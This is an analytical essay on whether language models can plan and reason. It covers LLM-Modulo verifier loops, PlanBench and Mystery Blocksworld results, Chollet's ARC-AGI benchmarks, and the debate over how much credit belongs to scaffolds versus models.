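The checker needs a precise statement of what each action requires and what it changes. Planning researchers write these statements in a formal language called PDDL, and the program VAL can check a plan for any problem written in it. The feedback can be as brief as "try again", or it can list every fault and suggest repairs. When a task has several kinds of requirement, several checkers can each examine the plan, and a controller combines the faults they find into one prompt. Language models may judge style, but the plan must pass every correctness check.

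People help to write the rules once for each kind of problem. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep them out of the loop itself, because someone who keeps prompting until the right answer appears may be supplying the answer. (They compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.)

Any plan the loop returns is guaranteed to be correct according to the stated rules, but the loop may not return one. With VAL as the checker, a language model solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds of feedback and 70% of problems about delivering packages. When the researchers disguised Blocksworld with misleading names, the loop solved only about 10%.

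These figures show how much the loop depends on the model's suggestions. GPT-4 solved about 35% of similar Blocksworld problems at the first attempt. If every attempt had that chance independently, 15 attempts would include a correct plan more than 99% of the time. For the disguised version, GPT-4's best first-attempt rate was about 4%, which would give a 48% chance of a correct plan in 15 independent attempts. The loop did much worse in both cases, so the model must have hardly ever proposed a correct plan for some problems, even after being told what was wrong.

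### PlanBench before reasoning models

Kambhampati's group built PlanBench in 2022 to measure planning without such help. Its best-known test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. *Mystery Blocksworld* renames the actions and relations in the same problems, so a model must "attack" or "feast" objects, and one object "craves" another instead of sitting on it.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report these results for models that received no worked example:

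| System | Blocksworld, out of 600 | Mystery Blocksworld, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 600 | 600 |

The first three rows were good evidence for Kambhampati's claim. A classical planner uses only the logical structure of a problem, so renaming things doesn't affect it. The language models lost almost all their accuracy, which suggests that they had relied on familiar wording. Even when the researchers told GPT-4 how to translate the strange names back into terms about blocks, it solved only 10% of the problems.

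The test may exaggerate the weakness, though. The pseudonymous forum author eggsyntax argued in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that phrases such as "pain object" conflict with the model's knowledge of English, and that people would struggle with the disguised problems too.

A later experiment avoids part of this objection by using meaningless names instead of misleading ones. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave an older open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing more of the names each time. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. Only the names changed, so they must account for the drop. But the model still solved many of the problems, which is hard to explain if it was only matching familiar words. With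 only 40 problems, the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

### What o1-preview changed

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, in September 2024. It solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also tested it on a version that used random strings as names, in case Mystery Blocksworld had appeared in the training data. It solved 37% of those problems, while earlier models had solved none.

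This is strong evidence that further training can give a language model more than approximate retrieval. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted much of this, describing o1 as an "approximate reasoner". They didn't count o1 as an LLM, so they could still maintain that LLMs can't plan, but that position no longer supported the claim that post-training yields only approximate retrieval, at least for small planning problems.

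In the same tests, o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 moves. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, it recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward solved the standard problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

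An LLM-Modulo loop wouldn't have identified which problems were impossible either. It would have rejected every plan until it reached its limit on rounds, and a user couldn't have told whether no plan existed or the model had failed to generate one.

### Against classical planners

By 2026, PlanBench was too easy for the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), since updated with newer models, reports an average of 97% for Gemini-3-flash across four PlanBench datasets, two of them with disguised names. A scaffold built around formal planning changed that average by only 0.1 points. The same scaffold greatly improved GPT-5.4's results, bringing it to 100% on three datasets and above 90% on the fourth. Strong models therefore differ in whether they still need help with these problems.

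Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which now also includes a 2026 model. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds from the 2023 International Planning Competition, some with up to 477 blocks. The language models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
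|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Kambhampati's original claim is clearly wrong for these systems if read as a prediction about what language models could do without help. Gemini's small drop with random strings also weakens the retrieval explanation. In its reasoning, Gemini recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the disguise, for example identifying the block-pushing game Sokoban from its structure. But its total fell by seven on those four kinds and by seven on the other four, so recognition can't account for most of its success.

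However, the totals combine very different results. Gemini did best on problems whose plans repeat similar steps. It solved all 45 problems of one such kind, while the best classical planner solved 38. On Rovers, which involves planning the work of exploration vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Gemini also used far more computing power.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, make a bolder claim for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from their employer, Google DeepMind. They asked for towers built from a growing number of blocks, each buried in a different stack. LAMA had difficulty at about 25 blocks, while Gemini found the shortest possible plan for some problems with over 100. They say Gemini tracks the optimum with "near-perfect precision", but they also report that it solved about 58% of these problems and found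 the shortest plan for only 21%. The problems also suit the simple method of uncovering each block in turn and placing it. When two of the required blocks were in the same stack, the proportion Gemini solved optimally fell to 10%.

Less familiar kinds of planning remain harder. In *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of topological puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 82% on the easy planning tasks, where people scored almost 100%. The best model scored 77% on *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests choosing among large numbers of software tools and is separate from PlanBench despite its name. These scores show that success on Blocksworld doesn't carry over fully to other planning, though they don't show that the models can't plan.

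Kambhampati's point about guarantees still holds after all these results. When a classical planner fails, it normally runs out of time or memory, so its user knows it has produced no plan, whereas a language model that fails usually returns a plan anyway. In Debnath and colleagues' experiment, Qwen never declined to answer. Corrêa and colleagues could count Gemini's 245 successes only because VAL identified the plans that worked.

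### A documented change of mind

In a June 2024 post, eggsyntax called general reasoning a "crux" for forecasts of AGI, meaning a question whose answer would change the forecast. The post defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. Its evidence that language models lacked this ability came from Blocksworld, scheduling problems and ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzle benchmark.

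The author argued that if the weakness was real, more scale might fix it, and if scale didn't, scaffolding might, for example by letting the model call a classical planner. If neither worked, AGI was at least one significant breakthrough away, and forecasts that extended existing trends to AGI within a few years were much less plausible. The author was unsure about scaffolding because early agent programs such as AutoGPT had disappointed.

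Five months later, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) revised the estimates, mainly because of o1-preview's Blocksworld results.

| Prediction | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving on Blocksworld and ARC-AGI as they scale | 75% | 100% (it had happened) |
| A language model alone reaches 85% on ARC-AGI before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation reaches it with Python and a simple loop | 60% | 75% |
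| The existing architecture, with scaffolding and tools, comes to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

The revision is sensible, but the new evidence came from training, not from the scaffolding that eggsyntax had been asking about. In the June post, eggsyntax discussed scaffolding at length, thought RLHF was unlikely to fix basic reasoning problems, and called "posttraining improvements" too vague to evaluate. Further training then produced the breakthrough on Blocksworld without outside software, so the result is little evidence about whether a scaffold could have done the same.

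One reader objected that success on toy problems doesn't imply a path to AGI, because people had already turned those problems into words and defined the available actions. This seems to be a valid criticism of using Blocksworld as positive evidence. Eggsyntax's narrower claim, that o1-preview had defeated the best evidence *against* general reasoning, holds up better.

In a later overview, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax considered the question settled and saw no fundamental limit in the architecture. He or she put the chance that language models, including reasoning models, will do most cognitive tasks as well as most people at 80%, unless something like a shortage of data or computing power interrupts progress. This is one person's judgment, but it is unusually useful because eggsyntax wrote down in advance what evidence would matter.

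### Discoveries from the same loop

Kambhampati and colleagues count FunSearch, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, as an example of their approach. In FunSearch, a language model writes short programs, and an evaluator runs them and scores the results. The best programs go back into the prompt as material for the next round. One of its tasks was to find large *cap sets*, collections of points on a special kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Such sets are hard to find, but a computer can easily check one by testing every trio of points.

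AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the method to larger programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Again, anyone can verify the answer by expanding the formulas.

These results are difficult to reconcile with the view that a language model's output can only repeat what people have written, since the discoveries weren't in the training data. They fit Kambhampati's position well. Most of the model's suggestions can be bad as long as a few are good and the evaluator can identify them. (Some researchers call such combinations neurosymbolic.)

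In mathematics, the checker can be Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow explicit rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects invalid arguments, however persuasive. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians still need to check those results in the usual way.

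Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the manuscript's claim. If a definition accidentally excludes all the difficult cases, a valid proof may establish something trivial.

### When the checker is missing or wrong

Many tasks have no external checker like Lean or VAL. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that essay writing has no formal measure of quality, and they would let language models judge qualities of this kind. The loop may still improve an essay, but it cannot guarantee that the result is good.

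A checker that tests only part of what matters can fail in a different way, by accepting a wrong answer. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts lists, and the checker tests it on three examples. A function that only stores the three expected outputs will pass. The more candidates a system generates, the more likely it is to produce one that passes this way, and the same can happen in training when a program supplies the rewards. VAL is much less vulnerable because it simulates the whole plan under a complete set of rules.

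Writing the rules for a checker is often the hardest part, and the checker's approval is worth little if its rules misrepresent the task. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) tested LLM-Modulo on travel and scheduling problems, and emphasises that the checkers had approved every solution the system returned. Three of its four sets of problems came from the Natural Plan benchmark. A reader of eggsyntax's June post found a meeting problem in that benchmark whose official solution relied on a travel time that the question never gave and left out one of the people the user was supposed to meet.

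Language models can help build the checkers. In an earlier travel-planning study, Kambhampati and colleagues used a model to list the checks a good itinerary should pass and to write code for several of them. The loop of planning and checking raised success rates to about six times the baselines, which were as low as 0.7% for GPT-3.5. But a model that writes its own checks can omit the same requirement from both the plan and the checks, so people still had to supervise it.

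LLM-Modulo's loop is general-purpose, but its checkers usually aren't, which limits what it shows about the scaffold claim. If people have to write a new checker for each occupation, the system's generality depends on how quickly they can do it. If models learn to write reliable checkers for unfamiliar work, much of this objection disappears.

### Can a model check its own work?

Letting the model do the checking would be much more convenient. Many people expected this to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take a long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection.

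GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When researchers had it criticise and revise its own answers, it did worse than when they took its first answer, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this is what one would expect from approximate retrieval, because a model that isn't really working through a problem doesn't benefit from checking being easier than solving.

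The value of an imperfect checker also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Let p be the chance that a proposed answer is correct, s the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the loop runs until the checker accepts something, and attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

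Suppose that the checker accepts 90% of correct answers.

| Chance that a proposal is correct | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts no wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 83% | 98% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 100% |

A checker that is right nine times out of ten works well on easy problems. But on problems where the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, most of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. A long loop would be most useful on these hard problems, so soundness matters most there. Running more rounds doesn't help, because the checker then accepts more wrong answers along with more right ones.

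Reasoning models are certainly better at checking themselves than GPT-4 was. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps without tools, which would be very unlikely if it couldn't notice its mistakes. Outside checks added little to Claude Opus 4.6's score in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*. So the 2024 claim that language models can't improve by criticising themselves is no longer a safe generalisation.

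An outside checker can still help. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found that pairing o1 models with external verifiers improved their performance and guaranteed the answers. A model is least likely to catch errors caused by its own misunderstanding. On one impossible problem, o1-preview insisted that its plan worked because the goal had been true at some point during the plan. On another, it counted block A as being "on" block C because A was on B and B was on C. A second copy of the model might interpret the rules in the same way, but VAL would reject both plans.

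A model's own checks may be good enough for a draft itinerary that a traveller will read before booking. When a plan controls machinery, even a 97% success rate means that about one plan in 33 is wrong, and running VAL takes almost no computation compared with running the model. The decision is harder when nobody has written a sound checker for the work and the options are the model's own judgment, another model's or a person's.

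## Unfamiliar puzzles and program search

VAL can check a plan because someone has written down the rules, but a solver of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles has to infer each puzzle's rule from a few worked examples and then apply it to a new case. Chollet expected language models to do badly at this, and for several years they did.

### Recalling a program or writing a new one

Chollet set out his objection in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He described a language model as a huge memory of small programs, each a learned pattern for turning one kind of input into one kind of output. On his account, the model retrieves whichever program best fits the prompt.

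Patel offered a school problem from the GSM8K benchmark as a counterexample. If a fifth of a class of 30 are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11, how many are some other age? Chollet answered that a model can recall the template for such questions and fill in the numbers. He didn't mind calling that reasoning, but he thought models lacked the ability to build a new program out of familiar parts when no stored one fits.

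Patel asked why larger models wouldn't acquire this ability too. Chollet agreed that larger models store more programs and generalise somewhat because they have to compress those programs into reusable parts. But he argued that a neural network is a smooth curve fitted to its training data, so it only generalises to cases near that data. In his view, more training gives the network more skills but doesn't help it learn new ones faster, and the world keeps changing in ways nobody can train for.

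His remedy is *program search*. A computer starts with a list of basic operations, such as rotating a shape or counting objects, and tries combinations until one reproduces the examples. Two or three examples can be enough, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. With 150 operations, there are about 76 billion sequences of five and about 6 × 10²¹ sequences of ten. Training a neural network, by contrast, finds good weights efficiently but needs enormous amounts of data.

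Chollet therefore wants to combine them by having a neural network suggest which operation to try next. If the network narrowed the 150 options to three at every step, a ten-step search would cover only 59,049 programs. He expected the search to form the outer structure of such a system, with networks inside it supplying intuition.

Patel said that his more optimistic friends also thought something was missing. They expected developers to add it fairly easily, with reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Chollet called the missing piece "the very hard and unobvious part", but agreed that the question was empirical.

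### What a puzzle looks like

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle contains several pairs of grids, usually about three. Each pair shows an input and the output it should produce. The solver then gets a test input and has two attempts at drawing the output. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each square has one of ten colours. A made-up miniature might have these two pairs, where 0 is an empty square and the other digits are colours:

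```
First pair            Second pair
0 3 0      0 0 0      2 0 0      0 0 0
0 0 0  →   0 0 0      4 0 6  →   2 0 0
5 0 0      5 3 0      0 0 0      4 0 6
```

The rule is that coloured squares fall to the bottom of their column and pile up. A program that moved every coloured square to the bottom row would reproduce the first pair but not the second, where two squares share a column. One that shifted the whole grid down by one row would reproduce the second pair but not the first. So the pairs can be used to check any proposed program. But a program can pass this check and still fail on the test input, because a wrong rule may fit every pair.

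*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) explains how the design is meant to stop preparation from helping. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so remembering the answer to one shouldn't help with the next. The puzzles require only what people learn in early childhood, such as counting and recognising objects, so a model gains little from having read more. Most importantly, some of the puzzles are secret. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 easy training puzzles and 400 harder evaluation puzzles that anyone can download. Another 100 are *semi-private*, meaning ARC Prize sends them to commercial models but doesn't publish them. The last 100 are private, and entrants' programs attempt them on a machine with no internet access.

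Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. GPT-3 scored zero on the public evaluation puzzles. GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private puzzles when asked directly for the answer.

Patel suspected that the format was partly to blame, because a person gets a picture and a model gets a string of digits. Chollet replied that a language model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles does well on small variations of them, so it must be able to read the grids.

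### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

In the interview, Patel wondered what the largest models could do with some scaffolding, and mentioned that two friends had just stayed up late trying. One of them was Ryan Greenblatt. Later that month he published a method that solved 50% of the public evaluation puzzles with GPT-4o:

1. The scaffold shows GPT-4o the puzzle as images and as text.
2. GPT-4o reasons about the rule and writes a Python program that carries it out. The scaffold repeats this thousands of times.
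3. An ordinary computer runs each program on the example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
4. The scaffold picks the most promising of the failed programs and asks GPT-4o to revise them. With the revisions, each puzzle gets about 8,000 programs.
5. Programs that reproduce all the examples are run on the test input, and the scaffold chooses its answers from their outputs.

If one program in 2,000 is right and attempts are independent, the pass@k formula gives about a 6% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 98% chance in 8,000. Checking the programs against the examples then eliminates nearly all the wrong ones.

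If GPT-4o had that success rate on every puzzle, the method would have solved almost all of them. It solved half, so the rate must have been far lower on many puzzles. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a score of 85% would take about 100 million programs per puzzle and cost several million dollars for 100 puzzles. Going from 8,000 programs to 100 million takes between 13 and 14 doublings, so they assume a gain of roughly three percentage points per doubling.

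Greenblatt first presented his 50% on the public puzzles as a record because the previous best was 34%, but that score came from the private puzzles. Critics pointed out that the earlier system had scored 52% on the public puzzles, so the two systems were about level on the only set both had attempted. Greenblatt accepted this and said he wouldn't have claimed a record if he had known. Chollet acknowledged that nobody had calibrated the two sets and that the private puzzles might be harder.

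The comparison with people had a similar flaw. The usual figure of 85% for an average person came from the easier training puzzles, where Greenblatt's method scored 71%.

ARC Prize then ran his program, which scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles and 42% on the public ones. ARC Prize allowed two answers per puzzle and Greenblatt had used three, which may explain part of the fall from 50%. The similar scores on the two sets are good evidence that GPT-4o hadn't simply memorised the public puzzles.

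Greenblatt wrote his scaffold for ARC, but GPT-4o was a general model. Chollet had told Patel that adding a tool for running code was legitimate, and that cheating would mean generating millions of puzzles hoping to anticipate the secret ones. Greenblatt's method was fair by that standard, though how much GPT-4o contributed to the result is a separate dispute.

The result was also weaker evidence for language models than it seemed. In the same year, Agnis Liukis scored 40% on the private puzzles by brute-force search, with no language model. His program combined operations from a small programming language designed for ARC-like grids. GPT-4o mainly removed the need for that language, since it could already write Python and propose programs worth trying.

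Jeremy Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a more selective search that raised the semi-private record to 53.6%. His scaffold ranks programs by how many examples they reproduce, then by how many squares they get right. It puts the best programs into new prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses these to write the next generation, up to 500 programs per puzzle. In a test on 60 training puzzles, four generations of 50 programs solved 45, while 200 programs written all at once solved 42. That difference is small enough to be luck, so it's unclear how much refining programs over generations helped.

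Berman doubts that the approach will generalise easily. ARC supplies examples that a computer can check instantly, and he thinks a checker for open-ended work might itself have to be an AGI.

### Training during the test

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman's team, MindsAI, instead updated its model's weights for each puzzle, a technique known as *test-time training*.

The developers first train a fairly small language model on public puzzles and many artificial ones. For each new puzzle, software makes variations on the examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping the colours, and briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. The copy then outputs the answer without writing a program.

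This raised MindsAI's score on the private puzzles from about 33% at the end of 2023 to 55.5% in November 2024. Chollet told Patel that such a model would score only 1% or 2% without the fine-tuning. He was enthusiastic because the model was finally adapting to each task. He regarded this as a shallow form of program search, in which fine-tuning rearranges the millions of small programs already stored in the network.

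He was less impressed by the preparation of Cole's model, which had practised on millions of generated ARC puzzles. A child does well without ever having seen one. The fine-tuning is a general technique, but nearly everything else about these systems was designed for the benchmark.

Ekin Akyürek's team also used test-time training, and its scores show why ARC Prize keeps some puzzles secret. Chollet and colleagues report these results for 2024:

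| System | Additions | Semi-private puzzles | Public evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None beyond a prompt | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None beyond a prompt | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview | Reinforcement learning to reason at length | 18% | 21% |
| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | Program search | 43% | 42% |
| Akyürek's team | Test-time training | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Program search over several generations | 53.6% | 58.5% |

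Akyürek's system scored 15 points higher on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize treats a gap of more than ten points as a sign of *overfitting*, meaning that a system has adapted to the puzzles its developers could see.

Program search and direct answering also tend to solve different puzzles, so combining them helps. A 2026 experiment by Case and Danger, reported in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, supports this part of Chollet's case. They built a program search with no neural network, which solved 13% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, for less than a hundredth of a cent each. They then combined it with NVARC, a test-time training system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, and scored 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard.

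### o3 in December 2024

At the end of 2024, the table's best semi-private score came from a scaffold written for ARC. On 20 December, OpenAI announced results for o3, a successor to o1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024.

ARC Prize now estimates that the first score cost $26 per puzzle and the second $4,560, while a person would charge about $5. The estimates have changed because OpenAI hadn't set a price at the time. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an initial figure of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. The second configuration used 172 times as much computation to gain 12 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling of computation, so extra sampling was an expensive way to improve the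 score even for o3.

The main addition was reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason at length. OpenAI had also trained this version on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knew how much it helped. But those puzzles are meant to show solvers what the tasks are like, and 300 is far fewer than the millions Chollet had objected to.

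Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" because o3 could recombine its existing knowledge on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI hadn't explained how the model worked, but he guessed that it searched through possible chains of thought, with a second model rating which were promising. He saw each chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language, and so saw o3 as doing a form of program search guided by deep learning.

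He admitted that this differed in two ways from what he had recommended. Unlike a Python program, a chain of thought can't be tested by running it on the examples, so another model has to judge it and may judge wrongly. He also believed that o3 relied on reasoning examples written or labelled by people. That second difference matters less now, because reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lets a model learn from its own attempts.

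In June, Chollet had used "program search" to mean a search through explicit operations that a computer could run. By December, he was using the term much more broadly, to cover a language model reasoning in English. If any long chain of thought counts, Patel's optimistic friends could accept that AGI needs program search, because the reinforcement learning they expected would provide it.

### From 3% to 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2

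ARC-AGI-2 appeared in early 2025 with the same format but more complicated rules. At least two members of the public with no special training had solved each puzzle. The version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released scored only about 3% in May 2025.

| Date | System | Score | Additions | Written for ARC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | About 3% | Long chain of thought | No |
| November 2025 | NVARC | 24% | Test-time training, artificial puzzles | Yes |
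| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | Long chain of thought | No |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | Repeated revision of answers | Yes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Long chain of thought | No |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | Long chain of thought | No |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Long chain of thought | No |

"No" in the last column means that nobody wrote a scaffold for the benchmark. It doesn't mean that the model had never trained on ARC puzzles, which for most of these models only the developer knows. (NVARC's score is from the private puzzles and the others are from the semi-private ones.)

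*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the most successful methods of 2025 as *refinement loops*, which propose a solution, get feedback on it and improve it. Poetiq, an AI company, put such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the score by 23 points and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues class this and the other harnesses they had seen as specific to ARC, but expect developers to build general versions into their products.

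The newer models soon made Poetiq's gain look small. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 61.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, in October 2026. The same benchmark that had seemed to need a specialised scaffold in 2025 needed none a year later. These models also keep their weights fixed while they work, so test-time training, which Chollet had considered essential, turned out to be only one way to adapt to a new puzzle. (Whether a model that adapts without changing its weights has learned anything is a further question.)

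Chollet and colleagues have another explanation for part of the improvement. Their prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is how ARC displays them. So it must have seen a lot of ARC material in training.

They call the problem *knowledge overfitting*. The model was trained on public puzzles similar enough to the secret ones to help, though it hasn't memorised the secret ones themselves. They can't tell whether developers did this deliberately, or how many points it adds.

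Their evidence shows that the model recognised the benchmark, which is much weaker than showing that it relied on practice. A person who had done many ARC puzzles would also know the colours but would still have to work out each new rule. But by Chollet's definition of intelligence, a high score counts for less if the model has practised on thousands of similar puzzles.

### How the predictions turned out

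Chollet was right in 2024 that making pretrained models bigger wouldn't solve ARC. GPT-3 scored zero, and four years later GPT-4o scored only 5%. In December 2024 he predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computation, and the released version scored far below that.

Chollet's prediction about timing was wrong. When Patel asked whether the best model in a year's time might reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical". The o3 result came six months later. Patel had asked about the biggest model available and had described something close to o3's training method in the same conversation, which weakens the possible reply that o3 wasn't the kind of language model Chollet had in mind. Developers found the "very hard and unobvious part" sooner than he expected, using the method the optimists had suggested.

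If o3 counts as a language model alone, it also reached 85% before any hybrid system did, an outcome that eggsyntax had given only a 20% chance the month before.

Since then, Chollet's claim has narrowed. In 2024 he said that language models could not adapt to anything new. In January 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that reasoning models had shown some *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They said these models could reliably automate a task, provided that the training data covered the subject and something could check the results. They maintained that people's reasoning isn't tied to their knowledge in this way. Machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce revolutionary ideas, they wrote, "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction".

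In the summer of 2026, Chollet commented on a dispute over how ARC Prize should test OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format" but allowing general-purpose settings "available to all API users". This is stricter than his view in 2024, when ARC Prize's public leaderboard accepted scaffolds like Greenblatt's, but it rests on the same objection to preparing for the test.

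### Has Chollet moved the test?

Critics can argue that no benchmark score could count against Chollet's position, because he takes low scores as evidence that models lack intelligence and responds to high scores by asking how the models achieved them and making a new benchmark.

Before anyone had a high score, he told Patel that the method would matter. A score of 80% wouldn't settle the question if the model had trained on millions of similar puzzles, but a "critical mass" of cases in which a model adapted to something truly new would change his mind. Within a day of o3 appearing to provide such cases, he changed his description of what these systems could do. That is hard to reconcile with the charge that he only changes his criteria when a system meets them.

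He also never said that a high score would amount to AGI, and CompressARC's result is one good reason not to. This network has only 76,000 parameters and learns only from the puzzle it is solving, yet it scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1. A system's percentage score therefore doesn't measure how close it is to general intelligence.

Language models did well on most benchmarks in 2024 but badly on ARC. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a forum essay that sides with Chollet, explains the dispute as a disagreement over which belief to give up in light of these results. Its author kept the belief that existing methods wouldn't reach AGI and gave up the assumption that the other benchmarks measured progress towards it.

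This reasoning is legitimate, but a skeptic can repeat it whenever a model passes a test, so it is persuasive only if the skeptic has an independent reason to distrust that test. Gemini's knowledge of the colours gives Chollet such a reason for ARC-AGI-2. But he can't say how much the practice helped, so he can't dismiss the high scores, even though they don't refute him.

The charge is stronger against his December 2024 claim that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this rule, task writers can study the latest models and choose whatever those models still get wrong. A system might do most paid work better than people and still not count as AGI because it fails one odd kind of puzzle.

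Even so, if the rule holds, such tasks should become harder to find. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a model passed 85%, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 16 months. On ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the puzzles with interactive games, scores rose from below 1% for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to 100% for GPT-6.2 in the year the benchmark was released. Part of the acceleration may be because developers now take ARC seriously and prepare for it.

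A developer could separate the effect of preparation from that of better reasoning by training two copies of a model, one of them without any data resembling ARC, and comparing their scores on secret puzzles. ARC Prize asked for something similar in 2024, when it noted that it hadn't yet tested a version of o3 without ARC training. Outside groups can't run this experiment on a leading commercial model because they don't control its training data.

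## Whether the model or the scaffold deserves the credit

A scaffold, like training on ARC-like puzzles, makes it hard to tell what a model's score measures. When Greenblatt's program search solved half of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with GPT-4o in June 2024, some readers took it as evidence that language models can reason, while others thought it was mainly evidence of Greenblatt's own reasoning. Greenblatt debated this with JWS, a forum writer who leaned towards Chollet's side.

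### The 2024 exchange

JWS admired the work but thought the intelligence in it came from Greenblatt. Because GPT-4o read the images unreliably, Greenblatt also drew the grids as text and picked out some of their features. He wrote long prompts with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and found adjustments that raised the score more than extra sampling would have. JWS argued that this was the hard part, and that scraping the internet and training a transformer on it is expensive but conceptually much easier.

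Greenblatt thought both deserved some credit. The score would have been much worse without his careful work, and the method wouldn't have worked at all without GPT-4o or a similar model. He compared the prompts to teaching, and the text grids to helping someone with poor eyesight. He pointed out that a child abandoned in the woods would be a poor programmer, so society deserves some credit for what programmers can do. He also conceded that you can build a system around people that removes most of the interesting thinking from their work.

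JWS still held that the solution was "an LLM + your scaffolding + program search", which is importantly different from an LLM.

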